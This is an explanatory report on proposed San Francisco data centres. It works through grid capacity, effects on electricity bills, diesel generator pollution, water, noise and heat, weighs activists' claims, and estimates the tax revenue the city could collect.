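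Demand does not always rise when planners expect it to, which is another reason for caution about the forecast. The supervisors' figures in 2001 implied a peak of about 1,000 megawatts, as does Trans Bay Cable's figure of 40 per cent. The 2025 peak was therefore about a fifth lower than in 2001, despite the technology industry's growth in between. Electric cars and heating may well reverse that decline.

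It is also unclear how the planners arrived at 1,000 megawatts. Grid operators must normally be able to lose any one major line without cutting customers off. If the planners assumed that every line was working, losing the Trans Bay Cable would leave 600 megawatts to meet peak demand of 800, so the figure probably already allows for an outage. If it doesn't, the city has no real spare capacity when demand peaks, and the case for keeping out large data centres is much stronger.

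Recent blackouts are poor evidence that the grid lacks spare capacity. About 7,400 customers lost power during a heat wave in March 2026, and SFist's *Over 7,000 PG&E Customers Lose Power Across SF Friday* (2026) reported a failed cable and an equipment failure in an underground vault. Worn-out local equipment can cause a blackout even when a city's main lines have plenty of capacity. But heavy demand on a hot day can strain old equipment, so a large new customer on a weak circuit could make such failures more likely.

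### Limits inside the city

A data centre can need more power than local circuits can supply even when the city as a whole has plenty. The San Francisco Planning Department's *320-400 Paul Avenue Data Center* (2014) describes how PG&E had to extend local 12-kilovolt circuits through Brisbane, Daly City and San Francisco to supply the data centre now at 400 Paul Avenue. PG&E's agreement for the site covered only 24 megawatts, so NOVVA would need another agreement to reach 36.

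In the new study, planners estimate the capacity of the 200 Paul Avenue data centre at 34 to 41 megawatts, according to The San Francisco Focal, while DC Hub lists it at 14. If the planners are right, the city already has a data centre nearly as large as the one proposed for Dogpatch, and the three sites with published figures total 46 to 53 megawatts rather than 26. The city's 800-megawatt peak already includes the current demand from these sites, except for NOVVA's, which began in 2026.

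One of the planners' options is a cap on the combined power of data centres, such as 50 megawatts. If the cap counted existing sites, it would be almost or entirely used up on the day it took effect. If it counted only new ones, the Dogpatch project could take nearly all of it. The planners also suggested treating a data centre inside another building as an accessory use if it draws five megawatts or less, and ten of those could add another 50 megawatts.

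### What happens when a local grid fills up

The grid is already full in Santa Clara, 40 miles south of San Francisco. The city has 131,000 residents and 58 data centres. Its city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, has a peak demand of 746 megawatts, according to the utility's director, Procos (2026), in *Keeping Data Centers Clean and in the Public Interest*. That is nearly as much as San Francisco's peak demand.

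The utility stopped accepting new data centre applications in 2023, KTVU reported. Some developers who had applied earlier finished their buildings but had no power for them. Fortune (2025) reported that a data centre Digital Realty applied to build in 2019 was still an empty shell about six years later, as was a 48-megawatt project nearby.

A shortage would most likely create a queue for new connections, because a utility can refuse or delay these much more easily than it can cut off existing customers. That is reassuring for current residents, but a new block of flats could have to wait because a data centre had taken the capacity first.

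Help from outside may be slow. Chelle Izzi, PG&E's chief commercial officer, said the company could not hire transmission planners fast enough, in Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). Requests from data centres and other very large customers had grown from one or two gigawatts to more than ten. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

Much of the new investment in power lines is going outside the city. CAISO approved a $6.7 billion plan for new lines in May 2026. The main Bay Area project described in T&D World's *CAISO Approves $6.7 Billion Transmission Plan to Meet California Load Growth* would strengthen supply to the southern Bay. San Francisco wants to expand its own line between Warnerville, in the Central Valley, and Newark, and wrote to CAISO about the project's future in its *CCSF Comments on the 2025–2026 Draft Transmission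 Plan* (2026). But Newark is across the bay, so a bigger line there would not by itself bring more power into the city.

In 2012 PG&E proposed another route into the city, a 230-kilovolt line from Moraga, in the East Bay, to Potrero, including 4.6 miles of cable under the bay. PG&E estimated the cost at $450 million to $550 million. The line was meant to let the city serve about 800 megawatts of demand, enough to meet its 2025 peak, even if it lost its existing alternating-current lines.

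### How much electricity would the projects use?

The load on power lines is measured in megawatts, but gigawatt-hours are more useful for working out bills and yearly consumption. A gigawatt-hour is the energy used by drawing one gigawatt for one hour. A nine-megawatt data centre running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 9 × 8,760 = 78,840 megawatt-hours, or about 79 gigawatt-hours.

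Few data centres run at full capacity all year. The California Energy Commission (2024), the state's energy planning agency, distinguishes a site's installed capacity from its peak demand, the most power it draws. Operators build in spare capacity, and a colocation site, which rents space to customers, may take years to fill. AI data centres run closer to the maximum, at 90 to 100 per cent of capacity throughout the year, according to Pasadena Now, a local news site.

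The best available figure for the city's total annual electricity consumption is 5,126 gigawatt-hours, but the source is weak. A commenter in the online discussion *San Francisco Weighs PG&E Takeover Amid Soaring Utility Costs* read it for San Francisco County from what appeared to be an official data tool, without giving the year. The figure is plausible because it works out at an average of 585 megawatts, or 73 per cent of the 2025 peak, and San Francisco's mild weather keeps demand fairly steady.

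The last two columns below assume that a data centre draws 60 per cent of its power capacity on average, which is reasonable for a colocation site but probably low for an AI site.

| Capacity | Use at 100% | Share of city use | Use at 60% | Share of city use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 MW (NOVVA now) | 79 GWh | 1.5% | 47 GWh | 0.9% |
| 36 MW (NOVVA as planned) | 315 GWh | 6.2% | 189 GWh | 3.7% |
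| 49.5 MW (Dogpatch) | 434 GWh | 8.5% | 260 GWh | 5.1% |

A single building in Dogpatch could therefore use 5 to 8 per cent as much electricity as all of San Francisco does now, though a hyperscale data centre would use much more.

### How a data centre can lower other people's bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much electricity people use, such as wires, substations and work to prevent wildfires. If a grid costs $100 a year to maintain and ten equal customers share the cost, each pays $10. If an eleventh joins and needs no new equipment, each pays $9.09.

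PG&E recruits data centres with the argument that they could lower its customers' bills. It estimates that customers "may save between 1-2%" on their monthly bills in the long term for each gigawatt of new data centre demand, according to a company announcement that Energy XPRT republished. Projects totalling about 1.4 gigawatts at 27 sites were in final design and due to come online between 2026 and 2030. They average about 52 megawatts per site, so the Dogpatch proposal would be fairly typical in size.

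Research partly supports the argument. The Brattle Group, an economics consultancy, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied electricity rates across states from 2019 to 2024. Ryan Hledik of Brattle said that places where demand grew the most also tended to have the largest falls in inflation-adjusted prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Utilities Have a Solution to Soaring Energy Prices* (2026).

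This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since cheap electricity attracts data centres. Most of those years also came before the largest AI projects. Hledik added the condition that a utility must have enough spare capacity to serve the new customer without major construction.

PG&E appears to have spare capacity on average, but not everywhere. Broadband Breakfast reports that only about 45 per cent of California's grid capacity is used. Utilities build for the busiest hours, so most of their equipment has room to spare at other times. A data centre that runs all night uses some of that spare capacity, but it also draws power on the hottest afternoons, when there may be little left.

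The Brattle and Berkeley study found that California's rates rose unusually fast from 2019 to 2024, mostly because of the cost of protecting the grid against wildfires. Data centres therefore do not explain most of the increase customers have already paid for, although Connie Chan claimed that AI data centres were driving up bills. Customers still have good reason to be sceptical when PG&E promises that data centres will save them money. *PG&E went from bankrupt to booming* (Fonseca, 2025) points out that the company's rates had risen 70 per cent since 2020 by the time it was promising those savings.

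### How a data centre can raise bills

Suppose the eleventh customer in the $100 grid example needs a new line costing $20 a year. If all 11 split the $120 total equally, each pays $10.91, up from $10 before the newcomer arrived. The original ten save money only if the newcomer pays more than it adds to the system's cost.

In October 2025 state regulators approved, with changes, PG&E's plan to build a substation and other equipment for developer STACK Infrastructure's 90-megawatt data centre in San Jose, at an estimated cost of $85.9 million, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025* (2025). At that rate, about $950,000 per megawatt, connecting the Dogpatch project would cost about $47 million, and perhaps more in a dense city where crews have to dig up streets.

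In CalMatters (2025), a ratepayer advocate worried that other customers could pay for upgrades in San Jose. PG&E estimated that the capacity in its plans could raise the city's electricity use to almost three times its current peak. Other customers are most at risk if PG&E builds for demand that never arrives, because the equipment still has to be paid for.

Data centres can also raise the price of the electricity itself by competing for a limited supply. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor attributed $29.4 billion (46 per cent) of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four annual auctions to data centres, Broadband Breakfast reported.

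PJM is an imperfect guide to California, which has no such auction. Electricity suppliers there sign contracts for the capacity they need, so a shortage would affect bills through those contracts instead. Data centres also account for only about a quarter of the growth in demand that CAISO expects over the coming decades.

California forecasts that data centres will add about 4,721 megawatts to the state's peak demand between 2025 and 2045, according to *Overview of large load trends* (2026), a report by the East Bay electricity supplier Ava Community Energy. In San Francisco, NOVVA's expansion and the Dogpatch proposal would together account for 1.6 per cent of that increase, so approving or refusing them would hardly affect the price of power in California.

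### Which effect is likelier in San Francisco?

By PG&E's own estimate, 49.5 megawatts of data-centre demand would lower its customers' bills by 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. A household that pays $200 a month would save 10 to 20 cents a month, or at most about $2.40 a year.

The possible cost is also small unless the city needs a major line. PG&E has more than five million electricity accounts, so splitting the whole $47 million cost of a connection like the one in San Jose would come to less than $10 per account, before financing costs. If that were in addition to the costs in PG&E's estimate, the savings would take roughly four to eight years to offset it.

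A new line across the bay would change the result. At the 2012 price, it would cost about $100 per account, or at least 40 years' worth of the savings from one Dogpatch data centre. The city may need the line anyway, so it would be unfair to attribute the full cost to one project. The data centre would make everyone start paying for the line sooner, by about two and a half years in the fastest-growth case for Dogpatch alone.

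Customers are therefore more likely to save a little if PG&E can connect the data centre with modest upgrades and the developer pays for them. Bills are more likely to rise if the project makes PG&E build a major line sooner and other customers pay for it. Either way, a data centre in San Jose would have almost the same effect on San Francisco bills as one in the city. Government Technology's *Oakley Becomes First Bay Area City to Halt New Data Center Proposals* reports that most of PG&E's data centre requests are in San Jose. The pause can therefore keep capacity free inside San Francisco but do very little about bills.

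That could change if San Francisco takes over PG&E's local grid, which it has wanted to do for decades. SFPUC announced in 2026 that the environmental report for the purchase plan was complete, and the plan next goes before state regulators. A city utility would spread its costs over San Francisco alone, where the Dogpatch project would account for about 5 per cent or more of sales. The possible savings would be much larger, but so would the budget shortfall if the data centre closed.

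### The terms that matter

The contract between the utility and the data centre largely decides who bears these risks. Four terms matter most:

- **Upgrades.** The developer can pay for new equipment in advance. If the utility later refunds the money, other customers are protected only if the data centre has bought enough electricity to justify the refund.
- **Minimum payments.** A data centre that reserves 50 megawatts but uses 20 should still pay for most of the capacity that the utility set aside.
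- **Leaving early.** A deposit or exit fee covers equipment that the utility has not finished paying for when the operator closes or moves.
- **Peak hours.** The operator can agree to cut its demand when the grid is close to its limit.

Cutting data centres' power use at peak times would help San Francisco most, because the city is short of capacity only then. A 50-megawatt data centre that could reliably drop to 10 megawatts on peak days would use 10 of the 200 spare megawatts rather than 50. Companies that train AI models can often postpone the work, but a colocation site that hosts hospital records cannot simply shut down its servers. Its operator could run diesel generators instead, which would protect the grid but pollute the air nearby.

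Regulators are already working on such terms. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between states, ordered six grid operators to address how costs are shifted onto other customers and to offer a service for customers that can cut their power use on request. California also has new laws on how data centres get their power, and the Utility Reform Network backed proposals that included extra taxes on the companies to help pay for the grid, according to The Frisc.

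San Francisco cannot set PG&E's rates, but it controls the terms on which it sells its own power. According to a 2026 ordinance of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's utility aims to supply all new developments where feasible, and large customers want its service because its rates are stable. If the city bought years of extra electricity for a data centre and the operator then moved out, the city's other customers could have to pay for it. The planners' proposal to require utility assessments for larger projects would give the city a chance to find such problems before approving a building.

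## What would they do to air, water and noise nearby?

A new data centre of 10 to 50 megawatts would probably add little to San Francisco's air pollution on an ordinary day, because Bay Area rules require new diesel generators to remove most of the harmful exhaust. Pollution would be much worse during a long blackout, especially near older generators. Depending on its cooling system, the data centre could use almost no water or as much as 10,000 residents use at home. Noise would depend mostly on the equipment and how close the nearest bedroom is.

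### Diesel exhaust

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, soot, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Nitrogen oxides include nitrogen dioxide. CARB, California's air regulator, warned in a letter about a proposed data centre that nitrogen dioxide irritates the lungs and can make asthma worse. The finest soot particles can pass through the lungs into the blood. California has classed diesel soot as a toxic air contaminant since 1998.

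Masley's *A crash course on US air pollution* explains that nitrogen dioxide levels drop within a few hundred metres of the source, while fine particles can stay in the air for days and drift hundreds of miles. Exhaust also disperses less from a low chimney than from a tall one. The people next door therefore get the most concentrated exhaust, and the rest spreads thinly over the region.

Backup generators rarely run. California limits testing and maintenance to 50 hours a year for each engine. The developer of a 99-megawatt data centre in San Jose proposed a limit of 20 hours and agreed to test only one engine at a time. The California Energy Commission's *Commission Final Decision* (2021) on the project noted that testing would rarely exceed 12 hours a year per engine.

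No such limit applies to backup generators in an emergency. According to Capital & Main, a Silicon Valley industry group told state legislators that data centres use backup power less than 0.07 per cent of the time (about six hours a year). But the regional air district found that nearly half the data centres it identified in Santa Clara, San Jose and Sunnyvale ran their generators for reasons other than routine testing between September 2019 and September 2020. At two of them, 40 or more engines ran at once. That period included California's rolling blackouts of August 2020, so generator use was higher than in most years.

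### How the air district issues permits

An operator needs permission from the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (BAAQMD) to install a large generator and again to run it. BAAQMD's *Best Available Control Technology (BACT) Guideline* (2020) limits emergency engines of 1,000 horsepower or more to 0.5 grams of NOx and 0.02 grams of soot per horsepower-hour of work. Operators usually meet these limits with a catalyst for the NOx and a filter for the soot.

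The limits apply to applications completed since January 2020, so they did not cover the 18 generators that the owner of 200 Paul Avenue proposed in 2013.

The district also notifies the neighbours. BAAQMD's *Public Notice* (2025) about one generator at a fire station in El Cerrito, in the East Bay, went to everyone within 1,000 feet and to parents at a local school. Applications in what the district calls overburdened communities also require public notice, and Bayview-Hunters Point probably qualifies. Residents who were surprised by NOVVA's data centre might therefore hear about the next one from the air district, even if they miss the planning hearing.

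### One generator, worked through

Amazon's planned data centre in Gilroy is a good model for the Dogpatch proposal because its first building would draw up to 49 megawatts. BAAQMD's *Engineering Evaluation Report* (2026) covers two smaller diesel generators for that building and 25 large ones, each producing 2.5 megawatts from a 3,634-horsepower engine. The large generators total 62.5 megawatts, but the state exempts the project from its review at the 50-megawatt threshold because the peak load is 49 megawatts.

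The most NOx that one large generator could emit in a year of testing is:

0.50 grams × 3,634 horsepower × 50 hours = 90,850 grams, or about 91 kilograms.

The same sum for soot gives 3.6 kilograms. The table compares this engine with the same model without a catalyst or filter.

| Running time | NOx, with controls | NOx, without | Soot, with controls | Soot, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
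| 12 hours (typical year of tests) | 22 kg | 165 kg | 0.9 kg | 3.9 kg |
| 50 hours (most tests allowed) | 91 kg | 687 kg | 3.6 kg | 16 kg |
| 24 hours (one-day blackout) | 44 kg | 330 kg | 1.7 kg | 7.8 kg |

Real tests probably emit more NOx per hour than the table shows, because the catalyst does not work properly until the exhaust has heated it.

*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that a generator of the same size emits 1.2 tonnes of NOx in 100 hours of tests, or 12 kilograms an hour, compared with 1.8 in Gilroy. The Texas estimate uses typical emission rates for diesel engines, so most of the difference is due to the Bay Area's stricter limits.

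Together, the 27 Gilroy engines could emit at most about 2.5 tonnes of NOx and 93 kilograms of soot in a year of tests. By contrast, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) found that the turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines.

Some local fears seem to come from data centres powered by gas turbines. Valrey recommends a video whose title accuses Elon Musk of poisoning a town, and Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines near homes in Memphis to supply its data centre's everyday power. The known proposals in San Francisco would use the grid instead.

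That could change if operators ran their generators to relieve the grid on hot afternoons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* says diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as gas power plants. If a catalyst cut the generators' NOx emissions by 87 per cent, as in Gilroy, they would still emit roughly 25 to 80 times as much as gas plants.

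### The petition to tighten the rules

On 22 April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) and 19 other groups petitioned the air district to change its rules for data centres. The signatories included the Marie Harrison Community Foundation, which works in the Bayview, and SPUR, a Bay Area planning group. They asked the district to:

- publish each site's daily generator hours, emissions and reasons for running;
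- treat all the generators at a data centre as one source of pollution;
- define an emergency more narrowly, and limit how long generators can run in one;
- set new standards that favour batteries and other backup power without exhaust.

The petitioners have a strong case for publishing the records. Operators decide whether an event is an emergency, and they keep the logs for 36 months at the data centre or another private location. The district can inspect the logs, but its staff told the petitioners that the logs are not public records because the district does not hold them. The district does release a spreadsheet of annual totals, but it has blanks for some engines and does not explain individual emergencies.

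The petition reports that 45 Amazon generators in Santa Clara ran for about 394 hours and 14 generators at a nearby site ran for 241 hours, but it is unclear whether these figures are sums for all the engines. If they are, the engines ran for an average of about 9 hours each at the Amazon site and 17 at the other, which is close to normal testing. If every engine ran for the full time, the pollution would be many times greater.

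In Gilroy, BAAQMD added up the emissions from all 27 engines across two applications, so the petitioners overstate how far it assesses each generator in isolation. But its method for assessing toxic pollution leaves out emergency use, when many engines may run at once. CARB had also raised concerns about how reviews of data centres handle emergencies.

Data centres often promise customers power 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The petitioners argue that an operator should not start its diesel generators just to keep this promise, because under the district's rules enforcing a contract is foreseeable and so cannot be an emergency. Their argument makes sense for a flicker on the grid, which batteries can cover. It is less convincing for a real blackout, which nobody foresaw and which affects the customers' machines regardless of the contract.

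Batteries can replace diesel for short outages, but long outages are harder to cover. The Center for Biological Diversity cites a 1,200-megawatt-hour battery that can run a 300-megawatt Meta data centre for four hours. A 36-megawatt site would need 144 megawatt-hours to run for the same time. The San Jose developer planned to store enough diesel for at least 30 hours. Running a 36-megawatt site on batteries for 30 hours would take 1,080 megawatt-hours, almost as much as Meta's battery holds.

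Amazon plans to use batteries or fuel cells instead of diesel for its second building in Gilroy. In August 2026 the district authorized 84 natural gas backup engines for a Microsoft data centre in San Jose, according to CEQAnet's *Issuance of Authority to Construct* (2026). The petitioners also oppose gas because it is a fossil fuel.

State law gave the district 30 days to answer the petition, which put the deadline at 22 May. No public reply has surfaced.

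### Estimating the harm to health

The best-known estimate of the health costs comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*. The paper estimates how much pollution comes from data centres' generators and the power plants that supply them. It then uses COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency model, to estimate where the pollution goes, how many people it makes ill or kills, and the cost of that harm in dollars.

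| Year | Cost from on-site generators | Cost from power plants | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.5 billion | $6.2 billion | 433 |
| 2028, slow growth | $0.9 billion | $10.8 billion | 705 |
| 2028, fast growth | $1.6 billion | $19.3 billion | 1,262 |

These figures cover the whole country except Alaska and Hawaii. On-site generators account for only about 8 per cent of the 2023 cost. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also attributes most of the industry's emissions to the electricity it buys. San Francisco has no large power plant left, so most of the pollution from generating electricity for its data centres would affect people elsewhere.

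The American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) cites modelling that puts the harm across California at $167 million to $266 million a year, or about $4 to $7 per resident. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates about $25 billion a year nationally, but that figure includes climate damage.

Han and colleagues also modelled the backup generators in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. They estimated 13 to 19 deaths a year and a cost of $220 million to $300 million, assuming the generators emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow. In 2023 the generators emitted about 7 per cent, which would reduce the cost to between $154 million and $210 million. The petitioners in the Bay Area cited the $300 million as health care costs, but most of it is the value the model assigns to early deaths.

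Virginia is also a poor guide to new generators in San Francisco because most of its engines lack the pollution controls that the Bay Area has required since 2020. Virginia's stricter standards took effect only in July 2026, and developers hurried to submit 19 applications under the old ones, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law* (2026).

Masley argues that readers can easily mistake Ren's paper for evidence of a large national problem. The paper partly supports this criticism, since it estimates that data centres accounted for 1.3 per cent of the health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings in 2023. Masley agrees that individual data centres can seriously pollute the air nearby, and notes that the paper does not count cancers from toxic pollutants.

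COBRA estimates harm by county, so its estimate is the same for a house beside 200 Paul Avenue as for one across the city. Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a particular project. A decision about Dogpatch would need a model of air pollution on the surrounding streets.

### Water

A data centre's water use depends on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 litres. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so operators have to drain some of it and add fresh water, which brings the total to about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour.

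Air-cooled systems use fans, often with refrigeration, to release the heat into the outside air. They need almost no water, though some spray it on hot days only. The term "closed-loop" can be misleading, because it may describe only the pipes that carry heat away from the servers. Those pipes can still lead to a rooftop cooling tower that evaporates water.

Running at its full planned power of 36 megawatts, NOVVA would use about 315 million kilowatt-hours a year. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that nearly all of this energy becomes heat and that the mixed system averages 0.2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

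| Cooling system | Litres per kWh | Water a year at full power | Water a year at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaporative | 1.8 | 568 million litres | 341 million litres |
| Air-cooled, with sprays on hot days | 0.2 | 63 million litres | 38 million litres |
| Closed loop with air cooling | Almost 0 | Very little | Very little |

If a San Franciscan uses about 150 litres of water a day at home, the evaporative system at full power would use as much as 10,000 people do at home. That is a lot for one building, but only a little over 1 per cent of the city's home water use.

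The city's own study could not show which row best describes NOVVA. A year of water bills would settle the question.

Cooling a data centre without evaporating water takes extra electricity, but less in San Francisco than in Arizona, because San Francisco's outside air is cool for most of the year. A permanent rule could limit water use in litres per kilowatt-hour and let developers choose how to meet the limit.

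### Noise

Fans and refrigeration units make a steady hum day and night. Generators are much louder but rarely run. The Environmental Health Project (2026) links chronic noise to poor sleep, high blood pressure and stress, and expects data centres to have similar effects. It bases this on research into comparable facilities, not on health studies of people who live near data centres.

Nobody appears to have published noise measurements from the streets around Paul Avenue, but the noise can be roughly estimated. Manufacturers commonly rate an enclosed generator at about 75 decibels from seven metres away. The Center for Biological Diversity says the nearest homes are 50 feet, or about 15 metres, from the generators at 200 Paul Avenue. At that distance, with nothing in the way, one such generator would produce about 68 decibels, roughly as loud as a busy street. A solid wall could reduce that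 to between 50 and 60 decibels.

If 18 engines ran at the same distance in a blackout, they would be about 12 or 13 decibels louder than one, which would sound more than twice as loud. Testing engines one at a time therefore reduces noise as well as exhaust.

San Francisco's noise law limits noise from commercial and industrial properties to eight decibels above the background level, and noise from fixed equipment to 45 decibels inside homes at night. If the hum of one data centre counts as background for the next, each new one built nearby can be louder than the last. The indoor limit does not rise with the background level, so it protects sleep better.

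### Heat

If NOVVA used all 36 megawatts it plans for the 7.5-acre site at 400 Paul Avenue, the site would release nearly 1,200 watts of heat per square metre, day and night. That is somewhat more than strong midday sunshine delivers. Spread evenly over a square mile, the same heat would come to about 14 watts per square metre.

A study led by David Sailor found that data centres in Arizona raised local temperatures by 4 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit (Gülen, 2026, *Data centers raise local Arizona temperatures by 4 degrees, study finds*). The effect would probably be smaller and less harmful in San Francisco, which is cooler and windier, though many homes there have no air conditioning for the occasional heat wave.

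Saving water can make this problem slightly worse, because an air-cooled system blows hot air into the neighbourhood, while an evaporative system releases most of its heat as water vapour.

### Bees, cattle and the world's drinking water

The strongest claims made in San Francisco have little or no support. For example, Valrey writes that electromagnetic fields from data centres disrupt bees' navigation. Bees can sense magnetic fields, and strong fields have affected them in experiments. But a data centre's fields come from ordinary electrical equipment and weaken quickly with distance. If these fields were a serious threat to bees, the fields from substations and power lines would be too.

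Valrey also warns that a tiny rise in temperature makes male bees less fertile, and asks what it might do to young men. But the laboratory studies that found serious damage kept bees at about 42°C for hours, which isn't comparable to what bees or people would experience on a slightly warmer street.

The article says farmers have reported that noise from data centres caused cattle to lose 30 per cent of their weight and led to large numbers of stillbirths, but it does not name any of the farms. Farmers weigh their cattle and count their calves, so losses on that scale would be easy to document. Noise can cause animals stress, but these reports are no basis for a decision about the Bayview. The worry that people there will lose sleep is better supported.

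Valrey repeats a claim that by 2027 AI data centres will use more fresh water than everyone on earth drinks. People drink about two litres a day each, or six trillion litres a year in total. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, data centres would need to use about 3,300 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year to evaporate that much. Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and will use at most 580 in 2028. Estimates of water use this high usually include water that power plants take from rivers and mostly return.

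### How small sites add up

Five 10-megawatt data centres need about as many generators as one 50-megawatt data centre, but the rules can treat them more leniently. The air district requires projects that could emit more than 10 US tons of NOx a year to offset those emissions with equivalent cuts elsewhere. The Gilroy project could emit 8.2 tons, including an allowance for emergencies, so it needs no offsets. Two separately owned projects of that size on the same street would need none either. Five operators that each test one engine at a time could also all run their tests on the same morning.

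Paul Avenue already has many sources of pollution. According to the petition, the data centre at number 200 is 100 feet from a railway and about 800 feet from Highway 101, and there are seven schools within a square mile. Rankings in the petition put the area in the 100th percentile in California for diesel soot and the 96th for asthma. The data centres did not cause most of this, but a small amount of extra pollution may do more harm to people who already have asthma.

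Nationally, too, EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* finds that about four million people live within a mile of one of 550 permitted data centres, and that these communities tend to have dirtier air. Companies often build data centres beside motorways and factories, so the data centres may not be the cause.

The worst case for Paul Avenue is a citywide blackout, when both data centres would start their generators at once. NOVVA's site, at its full 36 megawatts, would emit about 26 kilograms of NOx an hour if its generators meet the 2020 limits. Next door, 200 Paul Avenue would emit about 190 to 225 kilograms an hour, or about seven to nine times as much, if it draws the 34 to 41 megawatts that planners estimate and its generators have no catalysts.

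The age of the engines at 200 Paul makes this plausible, but only the air district's permit records could confirm it. If it is right, cleaning up the existing generators would help the neighbours more than stopping NOVVA's expansion, but the pause does not require any cleanup.

Blackouts that bad are rare. Virginia's data centres had permits for more than 10,500 generators by the end of 2025, according to the Breathe Project. During a severe cold snap in January 2026, the federal government allowed the data centres to run entirely on backup power. The grid operator said that none in the main utility's area needed to, according to Mountain Media News' *Lawmakers debate how to regulate data centers’ diesel backup generators*.

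A proper study of the combined effects in the southeast would need to measure:

- the age, exhaust controls and daily running hours of every generator, including those in hospitals and offices;
- nitrogen dioxide and soot outside the nearest homes, before and after a new site opens, with wind direction to separate the generators from the motorway;
- what people would breathe if every engine ran during a blackout on a still day, when a layer of warm air can trap pollution near the ground;
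- noise in nearby bedrooms at night, including low frequencies, with the cooling equipment on and off;
- each site's monthly water use, and air temperatures upwind and downwind.

Research from elsewhere cannot yet replace these measurements. In August 2026 the health department of Pima County, Arizona, published a review of research on how data centres affect health. Most of the research it found was about the environment. The department's director, Theresa Cullen, told the Arizona Daily Star that local studies of people living near data centres largely do not exist because the technology is so new. *Health implications of the rapid rise of data centers in Virginia* (2026) is also only an exploratory review.

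A majority of Pima County's supervisors cited the same review to support a temporary moratorium that described the harm to health as imminent. Supervisor Rex Scott, who voted against it, said that the review had not assessed any actual project and that the moratorium's use of it "paints with far too broad a brush." Scott was right that a general review cannot show what one building will do, but the lack of studies is not evidence of safety.

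To fill this gap, San Francisco would have to measure what people around Paul Avenue breathe and hear, then use studies of much larger populations to estimate the harm. Counting local asthma attacks would not be enough to detect a small effect, because too few people live within a few hundred metres of the generators and the number of attacks varies too much from year to year.

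## What would the city gain or lose by refusing data centres?

San Francisco would lose fairly little by refusing data centres. A data centre the size of the Dogpatch proposal might pay the city $7 million to $15 million a year in tax, at most about 0.1 per cent of its budget, and employ around 50 people. In return, the city would keep scarce industrial land for businesses that usually employ far more people in the same space. Refusal would barely affect the AI industry, because it can do nearly all its computing elsewhere.

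### What Santa Clara earns

Supporters of data centres often point to Santa Clara. Its 56 data centres pay $35 million a year in taxes into the general fund, which covers everyday city services, according to KTVU's *San Francisco approves, other cities consider bans and reviews on data center*. Most of that money depends on an arrangement that San Francisco lacks, in which Santa Clara's city-owned electric utility, Silicon Valley Power, pays 5 per cent of its gross revenue into the general fund. Santa Clara therefore earns more whenever a data centre uses more power.

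Published figures for the data centres' share vary widely. The Silicon Valley Voice's *Data Centers* adds the utility's whole $34.5 million payment for 2024–25 to $10.5 million in property, sales and use taxes, and attributes 13 per cent of the general fund to data centres. But homes, offices and factories also buy power from the utility. A City of Santa Clara fact sheet attributes only about $16 million of a $33 million payment to data centres. Data Center Frontier's *Powering Prosperity* attributes $24.6 million of a $37.3 million payment for 2025–26 to them. KTVU's $35 million could be that $24.6 million plus the $10.5 million in taxes, or the whole $34.5 million payment rounded up.

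The $10.5 million probably overstates what the City of Santa Clara keeps. According to the fact sheet, Santa Clara County receives about $6.5 million a year in property tax from the data centres, while the city receives only $200,000 to $400,000. The city also shares nearly $5 million in sales and use tax with the state and other agencies. Its income from data centres is therefore probably between $16 million and $30 million a year, or 4 to 8 per cent of the $362 million in general fund revenue it reported for 2024–25. That is a useful sum for a city of 131,000 people, though Mayor Lisa Gillmor exaggerates when she says data centres are "underwriting" the community.

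### What San Francisco could collect

To use San Francisco's streets, PG&E pays the city a franchise fee of about 0.5 per cent of its electricity revenue there. The city earns much more from its 7.5 per cent tax on business customers' electricity bills. Because San Francisco is also a county, it keeps more than half of the basic 1 per cent property tax, a much larger share than Santa Clara keeps.

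The table shows the estimated yearly tax from a 49.5-megawatt site if electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the building costs $10 million per megawatt, and the city keeps 60 per cent of the property tax. Servers add $5 million per megawatt at a colocation site and $25 million at an AI site. These assumptions are round numbers, and a real project could differ a lot.

| Tax | Colocation site at 60% of capacity | AI site at full capacity |
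| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity bill | $2.9 million | $4.9 million |
| Property tax on the building | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Property tax on new servers | $1.5 million | $7.4 million |
| Total | $7.4 million | $15.3 million |

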